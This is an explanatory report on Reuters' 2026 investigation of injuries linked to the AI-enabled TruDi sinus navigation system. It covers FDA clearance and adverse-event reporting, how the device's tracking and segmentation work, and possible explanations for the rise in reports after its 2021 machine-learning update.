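# Reuters' February 2026 Investigation of AI-Enabled Surgical Devices and Patient Injuries

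## What Reuters reported and how the United States regulates medical devices

On 9 February 2026 the news agency Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation into medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) and the patients they may have harmed. Reporters reviewed court filings and safety records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and interviewed doctors, nurses, scientists and regulators. They counted at least 1,401 reports of injuries and malfunctions, from 2021 to October 2025, about products on the FDA AI list, a list of authorised devices that use AI, which the agency acknowledges is incomplete. Their main example was TruDi, a surgical navigation system, which shows a surgeon where an instrument's tip lies on a scan of the patient. Surgeons use it in sinus operations,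 including balloon sinuplasty, in which they inflate a small balloon to widen a blocked sinus opening. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the device gained AI features in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The reporters also described complaints about fetal ultrasound software and implanted heart monitors, and spoke to five current and former FDA scientists who thought the agency was less able to review such products after losing staff.

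Reuters did not claim to have shown that AI caused any of these injuries. It wrote that the role of AI in the TruDi cases was unclear, and that it could not verify the allegations in the two lawsuits, partly because a court order keeps some of the supporting material from the public. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the TruDi business, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. Nearly all the public evidence on the question comes from the information that the US regulator requires before a device goes on sale and receives afterwards.

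Each device uses machine learning for one narrow job, such as marking the eyes and brain on a scan. In machine learning, engineers fit the software's behaviour to example data instead of writing it out rule by rule. None of the devices is a chatbot. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce more of it.

### Who made, sold and owned TruDi

Johnson & Johnson (2018) announced the US launch of TruDi in May 2018, after surgeons at two US facilities had completed the first cases on 16 April. Acclarent, a Johnson & Johnson unit in Irvine, California, that specialises in ear, nose and throat devices, sold the system. According to the announcement, Acclarent had developed it with Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson business, whose equipment tracks catheters inside the heart.

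The FDA's file on the second version of TruDi, from January 2020, lists Biosense Webster's Israeli company as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. This matters because Acclarent has told the courts that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. The 2018 announcement described a larger role for Acclarent.

Acclarent announced the machine-learning features on 30 September 2021, three years after the launch. Its president, Jeff Hopkins, called the new software "a leap forward" for image-guided operations on the sinuses and skull base (Acclarent, 2021).

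Johnson & Johnson then sold the business. Integra LifeSciences (2023), a medical-technology company based in Princeton, New Jersey, announced on 13 December that it would buy Acclarent from Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, for $275 million in cash at closing and another $5 million if Acclarent reached certain regulatory milestones. Integra LifeSciences (2024) announced on 1 April that it had completed the purchase. Integra LifeSciences' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2024, lists the amount paid as about $282.0 million in cash, before a working-capital adjustment of $4.2 million that the parties settled late that year.

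Johnson & Johnson therefore owned Acclarent when the AI features were added and during both operations that led to lawsuits, in June 2022 and May 2023. Integra bought the business afterwards. When Reuters asked Johnson & Johnson about the FDA reports, the company referred the questions to Integra.

Integra LifeSciences still sells TruDi. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), filed seventeen days after the Reuters investigation appeared, lists TruDi's single-use navigated instruments among the products behind a 2.2% rise in the company's ear, nose and throat sales. That figure covers the last quarter of 2025, so it cannot show whether the publicity affected demand.

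### How a device reaches the American market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers the simplest devices, such as elastic bandages, and most of these can be sold without prior FDA review. Their makers must still meet the general controls that apply to every device, which include registering with the agency, following good manufacturing practice and labelling the product truthfully. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls for a given type, such as a performance standard or a required test. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause grave harm if they failed, such as replacement heart valves.

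The FDA regulates TruDi as a Class II stereotaxic instrument, a category whose legal definition describes "a rigid frame with a calibrated guide mechanism" for positioning probes in the brain and nervous system. TruDi has no such frame. It uses a magnetic field to locate the surgical instrument and shows its position on a screen, but the FDA treats it as the same kind of product.

The class largely settles the route to market, and there are three main ones:

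- **Premarket approval** is the route for most Class III devices. The maker has to give the FDA scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, which usually means clinical trials.
- **De Novo** is for a new type of device, of low or moderate risk, that has no equivalent on the market. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new Class I or Class II category, and later products can compare themselves with the first one.
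- **510(k) clearance**, which takes its name from a section of the governing statute, is the usual route for Class II. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, an earlier one already legally on sale.

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have the same technological characteristics or come with data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question. The maker does not have to show that patients do better with the device than without it.

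The 2020 clearance of TruDi's second version shows how this works. The applicant, Biosense Webster, cited as predicates Acclarent's earlier navigation system and one from a competitor, Fiagon. Acclarent's earlier system was for sinus procedures only, while the new version was also meant for skull base operations. Fiagon's system already covered some of those, so together the two predicates covered the new use. In simulated procedures, the company measured an average error of 1.1 mm, which was worse than the 0.63 mm of Acclarent's earlier system but better than Fiagon's 1.79 mm. The company argued that the differences raised no new concerns. It also tested the system on cadavers but submitted no clinical data, and the FDA cleared the device.

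Version 3 followed in 2023, with version 2 as its predicate. The FDA received the application on 23 June and cleared the device on 21 July, again on bench tests alone. Premarket approval can take much longer, as another Integra product shows. Integra needs that approval to sell DuraSorb, an absorbable surgical mesh, for use in breast reconstruction. The company finished enrolling patients in a clinical study of DuraSorb in June 2023, the same month it submitted the TruDi application. In its annual report for 2024, it still only hoped for approval in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since version 3 was a revision of a device that surgeons already used and DuraSorb would be entering a new use. But the system is roughly meant to give revisions a light review, because the FDA has already looked at the earlier version.

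Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University's medical school in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI-enabled devices satisfy the FDA's rules by citing earlier devices without AI capabilities. Most AI-enabled devices do not have to be tested on patients. A maker can also use each version of a device as the predicate for the next. TruDi's second version, for example, was the predicate for its third. Clearance is therefore weak evidence either way on whether AI contributed to an injury. It means that the FDA accepted a comparison with an earlier device. For these two versions of TruDi, that comparison rested on how accurately the system located an instrument under test conditions and included no data on patient outcomes.

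### What an adverse-event report is

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on other people to tell it about trouble. An adverse-event report informs the agency that a device malfunctioned or was in use when a patient was hurt. It does not establish cause. The main duties, as the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets them out, are these:

| Who must report | What | To whom | Time allowed after learning of it |
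|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to lead to one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for urgent action to protect the public, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
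| Hospital or other care facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other care facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |

Anyone else, including surgeons, nurses and patients, may report voluntarily. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt no one, though they can. Doctors' offices are also exempt, because they don't count as care facilities under the rules. This exemption matters for TruDi because Johnson & Johnson launched it for use in surgeons' offices as well as operating rooms. If the system shows an instrument in the wrong place during an office procedure, the FDA may hear of it only if the surgeon chooses to report it or complains to the company.

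Much of the information therefore passes through the manufacturer. A hospital that sees a serious injury tells the company, which investigates and writes the report that the FDA receives. Manufacturers must also evaluate every complaint about a device, even a spoken one, to decide whether it is reportable. This makes sense because the company knows its product best and can examine the unit involved, but it also means that the account on file often comes from a company with an interest in how the event is described.

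Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists what a manufacturer's report must contain. The main items are details of the patient, the outcome, a description of the event, the brand and model of the device, and the results of any examination by the manufacturer. There is no separate item for whether a machine-learning feature was running at the time, so recording it depends on the person writing the description thinking to mention it.

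The public can read the reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* says the agency receives several hundred thousand reports a year, and warns that the data may be incomplete, inaccurate, late, unverified or biased. The agency has since begun moving to a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to companies, dates the launch to 11 March 2026, a month after the Reuters investigation, and explains that the duty to report has not changed. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* said MAUDE was scheduled to be replaced in May.

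The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* explains that reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, and no one has verified that the device caused the ones that are reported. There is also no count of how often people use each device, so reports could rise because a device became more dangerous, because people used it more, or because users became more willing to report problems. Reuters relayed the agency's further cautions that reports often lack detail, that the FDA redacts them to protect trade secrets, and that several can describe the same incident. Since 2018, some manufacturers have also been able to file quarterly summaries of malfunctions, so a single report may cover more than one event. The number of reports can therefore be higher or lower than the number of incidents, and it is hard to tell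 which from the total.

Integra relied on these limits when it told Reuters that the TruDi reports "do nothing more than indicate" that the system was in use when something went wrong. This is close to the FDA's own position on what reports can prove, but it understates what a mandatory report means. A manufacturer must report an injury when it learns that its device "may have caused or contributed to" the harm, and the device's presence in the operating room does not by itself meet that test. A mandatory injury report is best read as a suspicion serious enough to trigger a legal duty. It does not establish whether the suspicion was right or, if it was, whether the AI or another part of the system was at fault.

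## How the TruDi system tracks an instrument and what machine learning added

TruDi already used magnetic tracking when Acclarent added machine-learning features in 2021. Those features work mostly on the patient's scan. A fault in either part could mislead a surgeon, so a claim that AI contributed to an injury depends on which part went wrong.

### How the system finds the tip

Before surgery, the patient has a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, or an MR scan, which uses magnetic resonance. The FDA's summary of TruDi version 2, republished by the medical-device software consultancy Innolitics, describes the rest of the process:

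1. An emitter pad creates a weak magnetic field around the patient's head.
2. The field induces a current in a small sensor in the tip of the instrument. The current depends on where the sensor is in the field, so the software can calculate the tip's position from it.
3. A patient tracker, fixed to the forehead, follows any movement of the head so that the software can correct for it.
4. The surgeon or an assistant carries out registration, which means matching the patient's head on the table to the scan. Without this step, the system can place the tip in the magnetic field but not on the scan.
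5. The software draws an icon of the tip over the scan and updates its position ten times a second. An instrument moving at 10 mm a second therefore travels 1 mm between updates.

The system Acclarent launched in 2018 worked the same way. According to Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System* (2018), the main differences were that a ring instead of a pad produced the field and that the system used only CT scans.

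Registration is the step that depends most on the person doing it. ENTtoday's *Here Are Some New Advances in Sinus Navigation Systems* (2022) explains the contour method, which surgeons also use with TruDi. Software builds a model of the face from the CT scan. The surgeon then runs a tracked probe over the patient's face and head, and the software lines up the traced surface with the model. If the surgeon presses too hard, the probe dents the skin and the traced surface no longer matches the model.

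The surgeon traces the outside of the face but operates several centimetres behind it, so a small error in angle causes a position error that grows with depth. *Endoscopic Sphenoid Sinus Anatomic Considerations*, a study of 60 cadavers, found that the front wall of the sphenoid sinus, the rearmost sinus, lay on average 73 mm behind the bony point at the base of the nose. If registration is perfect at that point but tilted by one degree, the icon will be about 1.3 mm off when the instrument reaches the sphenoid sinus.

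### How accurate TruDi is

The FDA summaries of version 2 and version 3 contain these figures:

| | Version 2 (cleared 2020) | Version 3 (cleared 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy specification | 2 mm RMS | 2 mm RMS |
| Average error on the bench | 0.55 mm (standard deviation 0.7 mm) | 0.55 mm (standard deviation 0.2 mm) |
| Average error in simulated use | 1.1 mm (standard deviation 0.2 mm) | 1.2 mm (standard deviation 0.2 mm) |
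| Clinical data | None | None |

Root mean square (RMS) error is the square root of the average of the squared errors. It counts large errors more heavily than a simple average does, but it doesn't set a maximum, so a system can meet a specification of 2 mm RMS even if the icon is sometimes more than 2 mm from the tip. For example, a system that is off by 1 mm in nine measurements and by 5.5 mm in the tenth has an RMS error of just under 2 mm. Both versions of TruDi did much better than the specification in their tests.

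For the bench test, the company moved a sensor with a very accurate robot and compared the robot's positions with TruDi's. This checks the magnetic tracking alone. The simulated-use test adds registration, which matches the head to the scan, and the rest of the workflow. The average error roughly doubles in this test, so most of it seems to come from registration and handling the instrument.

*Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024) is a small study of TruDi version 2.3 in real operations. It covered 20 patients who had sinus surgery between August and December 2022. During each operation, the surgeon rested an instrument against bone and saved an image of where TruDi showed it. The researchers later used the system's logs to measure how far the displayed point was from the nearest bone. Across the 98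 checks, the average error was 0.93 mm. About 80% of the errors were 1 mm or less, and the largest was 3 mm.

When a senior surgeon registered the patient, the average error was 0.81 mm, compared with 1.5 mm for trainees. That gap is several times larger than the 0.1 mm difference between versions 2 and 3 in simulated use. Martin Citardi, one of the researchers, said in UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) that the person who registers the patient is often the least experienced in the room. He said the ideal registration error is under 1 mm, but that some surgeons report errors of more than 3 mm in practice.

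These operations took place about a year after Acclarent launched the AI features, so they are some evidence that TruDi's tracking usually worked well in that period. Allen and colleagues did not report whether the surgeons used those features. Another weakness is that engineers at Biosense Webster, which made TruDi, supplied the log data, and ENTtoday identifies Citardi as a consultant for Acclarent. The method can also miss some errors. If the icon slides sideways along a wall, it is in the wrong place but still close to bone, so the measured error stays small. Twenty operations are far too few to rule out a rare failure. Even if a serious error happened in one operation out of seven, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 operations.

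### What TruSeg and TruPath do

In its September 2021 announcement, Acclarent described two new features, TruSeg and TruPath, and said that the software package used "a machine learning algorithm".

TruSeg marks which parts of a scan belong to which anatomical structure, a task called segmentation. A surgeon can do this by hand, but it is slow. To automate it with machine learning, engineers typically train software on scans in which people have already outlined the structures. The software can then label a new scan, but it is more likely to make errors when a patient's anatomy is unusual, for instance after earlier surgery.

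TruDi then uses the labels as "beacons", Acclarent's term, and alerts the surgeon if a tracked instrument approaches a labelled structure. The company gave the eyes and brain as examples but did not mention the carotid arteries, which supply the brain and are the subject of both Texas lawsuits. It also did not publish the distance at which an alert sounds or any measure of how accurate the labels are. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies that suit's allegations.

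TruPath plans a route between two points that the surgeon picks on the scan. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Reuters, Acclarent said the software calculates the "shortest, valid path" between them. In the announcement, "valid" means that the path does not cross bone. To find such a path, the software has to interpret the scan to distinguish bone from open space. Finding the shortest route after that does not require machine learning, because programmers have had rule-based methods for it since the 1950s. Acclarent did not specify which steps use machine learning.

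Good labels can help surgeons. Itayem, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), in *Increased Accuracy, Confidence, and Efficiency in Anterior Ethmoidal Artery Identification*, found that surgeons and trainees were better at identifying a small artery near the eye, and more confident, when they had segmented images. But that confidence could also make a surgeon slower to notice a wrong label.

There is no public evidence that machine learning also changed how TruDi tracks instruments or registers the patient. Acclarent claimed "real-time feedback" during surgery, but that phrase could refer only to the alerts, which combine the labels with the position that TruDi was already tracking. The FDA summary of version 3 lists the magnetic tracking and the registration probe as the same as in version 2, which the agency cleared before the AI launch. This is fairly good evidence that the hardware and the basic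 method did not change, but weaker evidence about the registration software, because a company could rewrite the matching algorithm without changing anything in that comparison.

### Misplaced tips and mislabelled scans

TruDi could therefore mislead a surgeon by showing the instrument's tip in the wrong place, or by showing it in the right place but mislabelling the anatomy beside it.

When the system shows an instrument's tip in the wrong place, the cause usually has nothing to do with machine learning. Allen and colleagues list magnetic field disturbances, human error, faulty hardware and mistakes by the registration algorithm. The patient tracker could also slip on the forehead. A surgeon can often catch such an error by touching an easily recognised landmark seen through the endoscope, a thin camera in the nose, and checking that the icon appears on the same landmark. Allen and colleagues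 advise surgeons to keep checking throughout the operation.

That check would not reveal a wrong label. Suppose TruSeg marks the edge of the brain 2 mm too far back. The icon still lands on the right landmark, but the alert comes 2 mm too late. To catch this, the surgeon must compare the coloured labels with the original scan underneath, ideally before the operation starts. TruPath could fail similarly, by drawing a path through bone so thin that the software treated it as open space.

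The alerts depend on both the tracking and the labels, because TruDi has to calculate the distance between the tracked tip and the labelled structure. If TruDi gets the tip's position wrong, the alert can fail even when every label is correct. A surgeon who gets no warning near the eye can't tell from that alone whether the tracking or the labelling was at fault.

According to Reuters, most of the injuries in the FDA's reports on TruDi allegedly involved the system misinforming surgeons about where their instruments were. Taken literally, this describes a misplaced tip, which would be a fault in the tracking, which predates the AI. But someone reporting an accident might also write "wrong location" when the icon was right and a label was wrong. Telling the two apart requires the saved images and system logs from the operation. TruDi logs each procedure, but Allen and colleagues note that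 the tools for displaying the log are not commercially available.

Adding AI could also have harmed the tracking indirectly. The navigation software handles both, and adding one feature can accidentally break another. The FDA's 2017 guidance for manufacturers, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, warns about such unintended effects, which are more likely when the parts of a program are not clearly separated. If the 2021 update damaged the tracking this way, a lawyer could fairly argue that the decision to add AI caused the error, even if the machine-learning algorithm itself worked properly. Public documents don't show whether this happened, but it is a realistic kind of failure, since the FDA attributed a 2023 fault in TruDi's display of one instrument to a software design change.

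### What a small error means beside the carotid artery

There is little room for either kind of error in the sphenoid sinus, for example. The internal carotid arteries run along its walls, and often only a thin layer of bone separates them from the space where the surgeon is working.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Relationships of sphenoid sinus pneumatization with internal carotid artery characteristics*, measured the thinnest part of this bone on CT scans from a hospital in Seoul. The bone was less than 1 mm thick in about half of the 635 measurements, with 103 (16%) below 0.5 mm and another 211 (33%) between 0.5 and 1 mm. The patients were having surgery through the sphenoid sinus to reach the base of the skull, so they may not be typical of people with sinusitis.

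Some people have no bone over the artery, but estimates of how many vary widely. *Endoscopic Sphenoid Sinus Anatomic Considerations* reports a bare artery in 24 of 120 sinuses, or 20%. *Risky anatomical variations of sphenoid sinus and surrounding structures*, which used 230 CT scans, puts the figure at 0.4%, although the artery bulged into the sinus in 26.3%. The gap is too wide to be chance, and may come from how each team decided that bone was missing or from differences between the populations.

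If the screen shows the edge of an instrument 1 mm short of the sinus wall, and the bone is 1 mm thick, the artery appears to be 2 mm away. The table shows the real distance if TruDi's entire error makes the instrument look farther from the artery than it is. The errors are the average in real operations (rounded to 0.9 mm), version 3's average in simulated use (1.2 mm), the number in the specification (2 mm) and the largest error that Allen and colleagues measured (3 mm).

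| Bone thickness | Distance to artery on screen | Real distance, 0.9 mm error | 1.2 mm error | 2 mm error | 3 mm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2 mm | 1.1 mm | 0.8 mm | Touching | 1 mm inside |
| 0.5 mm | 1.5 mm | 0.6 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.5 mm inside | 1.5 mm inside |
| None | 1 mm | 0.1 mm | 0.2 mm inside | 1 mm inside | 2 mm inside |

This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. If an error is equally likely to point in any direction, on average only half of it lies along the line between the tip and the artery. Half the time, that part makes the tip look closer to the artery than it is, which is the safer mistake. The surgeon also has the endoscope and can often feel the instrument meet bone. However, a registration error does not average out over an operation. If registration has shifted the icon by 2 mm at the back of the sphenoid sinus, the icon will probably be off by about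 the same amount each time the surgeon returns there.

The width of the instrument also matters, because TruDi tracks the centre of the tip. Allen and colleagues give the diameter of the probe as 1.4 mm and that of the suction tool as 3.4 mm, so the edge of the suction tool is 1.7 mm from the tracked point. TruDi draws the icon to scale, which lets the surgeon allow for this, but a surgeon who looks only at the centre of the icon could use up most of a 2 mm margin even with no error in the system.

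A labeling error can add to the tracking error. Suppose the software outlines the artery with its edge 1 mm too far from the sinus. A tracking error of 1.2 mm in the same direction would bring the total to 2.2 mm, enough to reach an artery that appears to be 2 mm away. If the two errors are independent and point in random directions, a typical total is closer to 1.6 mm (the square root of 1.2² + 1²). The 1 mm is an assumption, because Acclarent has not published the real figure.

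At these distances, a surgeon cannot reliably determine from TruDi which side of the bone the tip is on, even when the system meets its specification. An injured carotid artery is therefore weak evidence that the system malfunctioned, and even weaker evidence that AI was involved. An error of 5 or 10 mm, by contrast, would be far outside the test results and would need a specific explanation, such as failed registration or a software fault. Acclarent warned in the 2021 announcement that inaccurate navigation could lead to injuries to the eye sockets or the central nervous system.

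### Whether the 2021 update had its own clearance

The FDA cleared version 2 in 2020 (K192397) and version 3 in 2023 (K231862). Acclarent launched TruSeg and TruPath between those clearances. If the company had applied for a separate clearance in 2021, the FDA would have had to review the new features before they went on sale, and there would probably be a public summary of the tests.

The summary of version 3 lists two software enhancements that sound closely related to the AI features: manual editing of the segmentation and a 3D view of the path to a target. It does not mention machine learning or AI. It describes the changes as additions to version 2. A surgeon would have little reason to edit a segmentation unless the software could already produce one, which suggests that segmentation was part of the product before version 3.

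Several records indicate that the 2021 update had no clearance of its own:

- Innolitics' *Ear, Nose, And Throat Stereotaxic Instrument*, a list of clearances in TruDi's product category, has no TruDi navigation system between January 2020 and July 2023. The only TruDi products in that period are a probe, a curette (a scraping instrument) and a shaver blade.
- beudamed's *FDA 510(k)*, which lists Acclarent's clearances across categories, has none from 2021. It would not include any that Biosense Webster obtained under its own name.
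- When the FDA cleared the shaver blade in July 2022, ten months after the AI launch, the accompanying summary still identified the navigation system by its January 2020 number.
- The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) also lists software version 2.3.1 under the January 2020 clearance.

Acclarent most likely sold the AI features under the 2020 clearance, but the records don't quite prove it. Another company might have obtained a clearance for the segmentation software in a different product category. Or the 2020 application might have already described some of these features, and Acclarent released them later.

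Selling a changed device under an old clearance can be perfectly legal. Under the federal rule, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) clearance if it makes a major change to the intended use, or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The manufacturer makes the initial decision itself. The FDA guidance, which is not binding, recommends working through these questions:

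1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, or only restore the device to its cleared specification? If so, a new application is probably unnecessary.
2. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control effectively? If so, the company probably has to apply.
3. Does the change require a new or modified safeguard to prevent serious harm? If so, it probably has to apply.
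4. Could the change significantly affect how the device performs its intended clinical job? If so, it probably has to apply.

If none of these points to a new application, the company keeps a record of its reasoning on file. For each change, it must compare the device with the last version the FDA cleared, so that a series of small changes can't add up to a large one without review.

There is a reasonable case that TruSeg needed a new clearance. A missing alert near the eye or brain could lead to a serious injury, and under the guidance, companies should judge the risk by severity alone when they can't estimate how likely a software failure is to cause harm. They should also usually apply for a new clearance when they intend a change to make a device significantly safer. In the 2021 announcement, Charles Ebert, a surgeon and paid consultant to Acclarent, said the technology could help surgeons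 "avoid unintended consequences".

The case against requiring a new clearance is that TruDi's intended use stayed the same. Surgeons could still see the original scan, the icon and the endoscope view, and they could ignore the new features. On this view, the alerts supplemented safeguards that already worked, and under the guidance a redundant safeguard probably doesn't need a new application. Much depends on whether surgeons treated the alerts as a backup or came to rely on them. The case for a new clearance seems somewhat stronger, because a warning system is useful only if people respond to it, and some of them will then take silence to mean they are safe. But the FDA has not publicly ruled on the question, and a company could have concluded in good faith that it didn't need a new clearance.

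If the AI features had no separate clearance, that would mean only that the FDA had not reviewed them before surgeons began using them. The agency may have learned more in 2023, since the guidance asks companies to include earlier uncleared changes in their next application. The full application for version 3 could therefore describe TruSeg in detail even though the public summary does not. If Acclarent decided in 2021 that it did not need a new clearance, the manufacturer's files should contain its written reasons, and FDA investigators can ask to see them.

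## The rise in reports about TruDi after 2021

Reuters found that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injured patient before Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi. Afterwards, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

The first period in the table runs from the first TruDi operations to the announcement of the AI features, and the second runs from then to November 2025. Because the periods differ in length, yearly rates are a fairer comparison than totals.

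| | Before the AI features | After the AI features |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 April 2018 to 30 September 2021 (3.5 years) | October 2021 to November 2025 (about 4.1 years) |
| Reports | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | 2.3 | 24 |
| People reported injured | 1 | At least 10 |
| People reported injured per year | 0.3 | 2.4 |

If the periods are rounded to three and four years, the rates are about 2.7 and 25 reports a year. Either way, the number of reports per operation would have stayed the same only if surgeons had used TruDi roughly nine or ten times as often in the later period.

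The FDA warns against using these reports to evaluate changes in how often something happens, but a rise this large still needs an explanation. The earlier total of eight is small and could have been unusually low by chance. Even if a typical total for that period were 16, the yearly rate would still have risen about fivefold.

The comparison also divides the reports by date rather than software version. Hospitals do not all install updates immediately, so some of the later reports may concern systems without AI features.

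### The injuries

Reuters described four of the injuries. In one, cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon mistakenly punctured the base of the skull. The other two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued. Reuters did not say whether TruSeg or TruPath was running in any of the four operations.

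Sinus surgery can cause these injuries even when a navigation system plays no part. ENTtoday's *What Are Common Balloon Sinuplasty Complications* summarises a study of 208 FDA reports about balloon devices made by Acclarent and two competitors. Cerebrospinal fluid leaks were among the most common complications in patients. The reports ran from January 2008 to January 2019, so they all predate TruDi's AI features, and most predate TruDi itself.

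A leak alone is therefore poor evidence of a navigation fault. But most of the TruDi injury reports also allege that the system showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. As the accuracy tests showed, such an error could have many causes unrelated to machine learning.

### Whether surgeons simply used TruDi more

TruDi was a new product in 2018, so surgeons almost certainly used it more after 2021 than before. Neither Acclarent nor Integra has published how many systems are in use or how many operations have used them, but a few other figures give a rough idea.

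A recall in October 2025 allows a rough estimate of the number of TruDi systems in the United States. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of the FDA's record, lists 1,198 TruDi instrument adapters distributed nationwide. If each system had one adapter, there were about 1,200 systems by then, though the real number could be lower because some hospitals may have had spares.

If use of TruDi grew steadily from zero in April 2018, average use after the update would have been about three times the average before it. At a constant rate of reports per operation, the eight reports before the update would then lead to about 30 afterwards, well below 100. Steady growth could more easily explain the rise in injuries, from one before the update to ten after it. Even if TruDi had become no more dangerous, there would be about a 30% chance of a split at least that uneven.

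Use of TruDi may not have grown steadily, however. Hospitals often adopt new equipment slowly at first, and American hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations in 2020. If use grew with the square of the time since launch, average use would have risen about eightfold, enough to explain most of the increase in reports.

Two other recalls suggest that TruDi was already well established before the AI update, which makes a ninefold rise in average use harder to believe, though still possible. In March 2019, Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments that had gone to six states, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020). In November 2021, it recalled 1,543 that had gone to 39 states (RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021)). These counts cover only faulty instruments, not everything Acclarent had sold.

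Sales figures for the later years are less specific. Integra LifeSciences (2025) reported that its ear, nose and throat sales were flat in the second quarter of 2025 because weaker sales of sinus balloons and the timing of equipment purchases offset growth in sales of TruDi's disposable instruments. It reported flat sales and growth in TruDi disposables again in the third quarter, but did not say how much disposable sales grew in either quarter. Surgeons need new disposables for each operation, so use of TruDi was probably still rising.

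Better data would settle much of this. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that protects the rectum during prostate radiotherapy, compared FDA reports with yearly US sales figures from the manufacturer. Integra could publish the same kind of figures for TruDi.

### New and faulty instruments

TruDi also gained more instruments over time, and each type has to be calibrated so that the system knows where its tip is in relation to the sensor. RegDataLab's *PGW — Ear, Nose, And Throat Stereotaxic Instrument Class II* lists the dates on which the FDA cleared them:

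- suction instruments in July 2018
- a guide wire in May 2019
- a probe in March 2020
- a curette in August 2020
- a shaver blade in July 2022

Surgeons therefore had neither the probe nor the curette for more than half of the earlier period, and no version of TruDi was cleared for skull base surgery until January 2020. Skull base surgeons work right beside the brain and sometimes open the bone deliberately, so a rise in fluid leaks could partly reflect TruDi's use in riskier operations.

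The November 2021 recall began six weeks after Acclarent announced the AI features and covered suction instruments that were incorrectly calibrated. According to RegDataLab, the possible consequences included damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve and a cerebrospinal fluid leak. The lot numbers look like dates, and if they are, the company made the instruments between March 2019 and July 2021. Machine learning could not have caused this fault, but if a surgeon noticed and reported the error in October 2021, the report would count towards the total after the AI update.

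Similar problems led to several recalls. A 2023 software recall concerned the displayed position of the curette. In July 2024, Integra recalled 265 suction instruments because the screen could show the tip in the wrong place, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, 0 Degrees* (2024). The October 2025 recall concerned certain combinations of adapter and patient tracker that could make the system less accurate than specified.

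Faulty instruments are the best-documented explanation that doesn't involve AI. They produce the same complaint that Reuters found in most of the injury reports, and the company acknowledged the faults. But the 2019 recall was for the same general problem, a wrong display of the instrument's tip, and the FDA received only eight reports in the entire earlier period. Faulty instruments explain the increase only if they affected many more operations after 2021, or if people became more likely to report them.

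### Changes in reporting

People may well have become more likely to report problems. A recall prompts hospitals to look for a particular fault, and some will find it or remember an earlier case. A manufacturer can also learn of an injury from a lawsuit and then report it. Integra's purchase of the business in April 2024 might have changed how staff handled complaints, although there is no public evidence that it did. Reuters published its investigation after the period covered by its count, so the investigation can't have prompted any of these reports.

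If recalls were a major cause of the rise, reports should cluster in the months after each recall. Reuters published only totals for the two periods, which could reflect either a few bursts or a steady rise. A monthly count, with the software version for each report, would be much more informative.

Duplicate reports probably explain less of the increase. To account for all of it, each incident after the update would have to have led to about nine reports, compared with one before. Duplicates also affect the injury count less, because Reuters counted injured people rather than reports.

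Summary reports could have a larger effect. The FDA's *Product Classification* lists TruDi's product category as eligible for them. If Acclarent had used summaries before 2021 and individual reports afterwards, the total could have risen sharply without any change in the device. Nobody has shown that Acclarent made this switch. Summaries cover only malfunctions, so the switch couldn't account for the rise in reported injuries.

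### Other changes to the software

TruDi's software also changed in ways other than the AI features during these years. Version 3 came out in July 2023, almost halfway through the later period, and a separate software design change led to that year's recall.

The effects of such changes are hard to separate from the effect of AI because hospitals receive each release as a whole, and a rise in reports afterward could come from anything in it. Comparing operations done in the same months on the same software version, some with the AI features on and some with them off, would help. TruDi's logs might make that possible if they record which features the surgeon used.

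### Reports about rival systems

Surgeons had trouble with navigation systems before TruDi existed. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (June 2017) relayed an FDA warning that accuracy errors had led to deaths and serious injuries. The agency thought that many factors contributed and that no particular system was riskier than the others.

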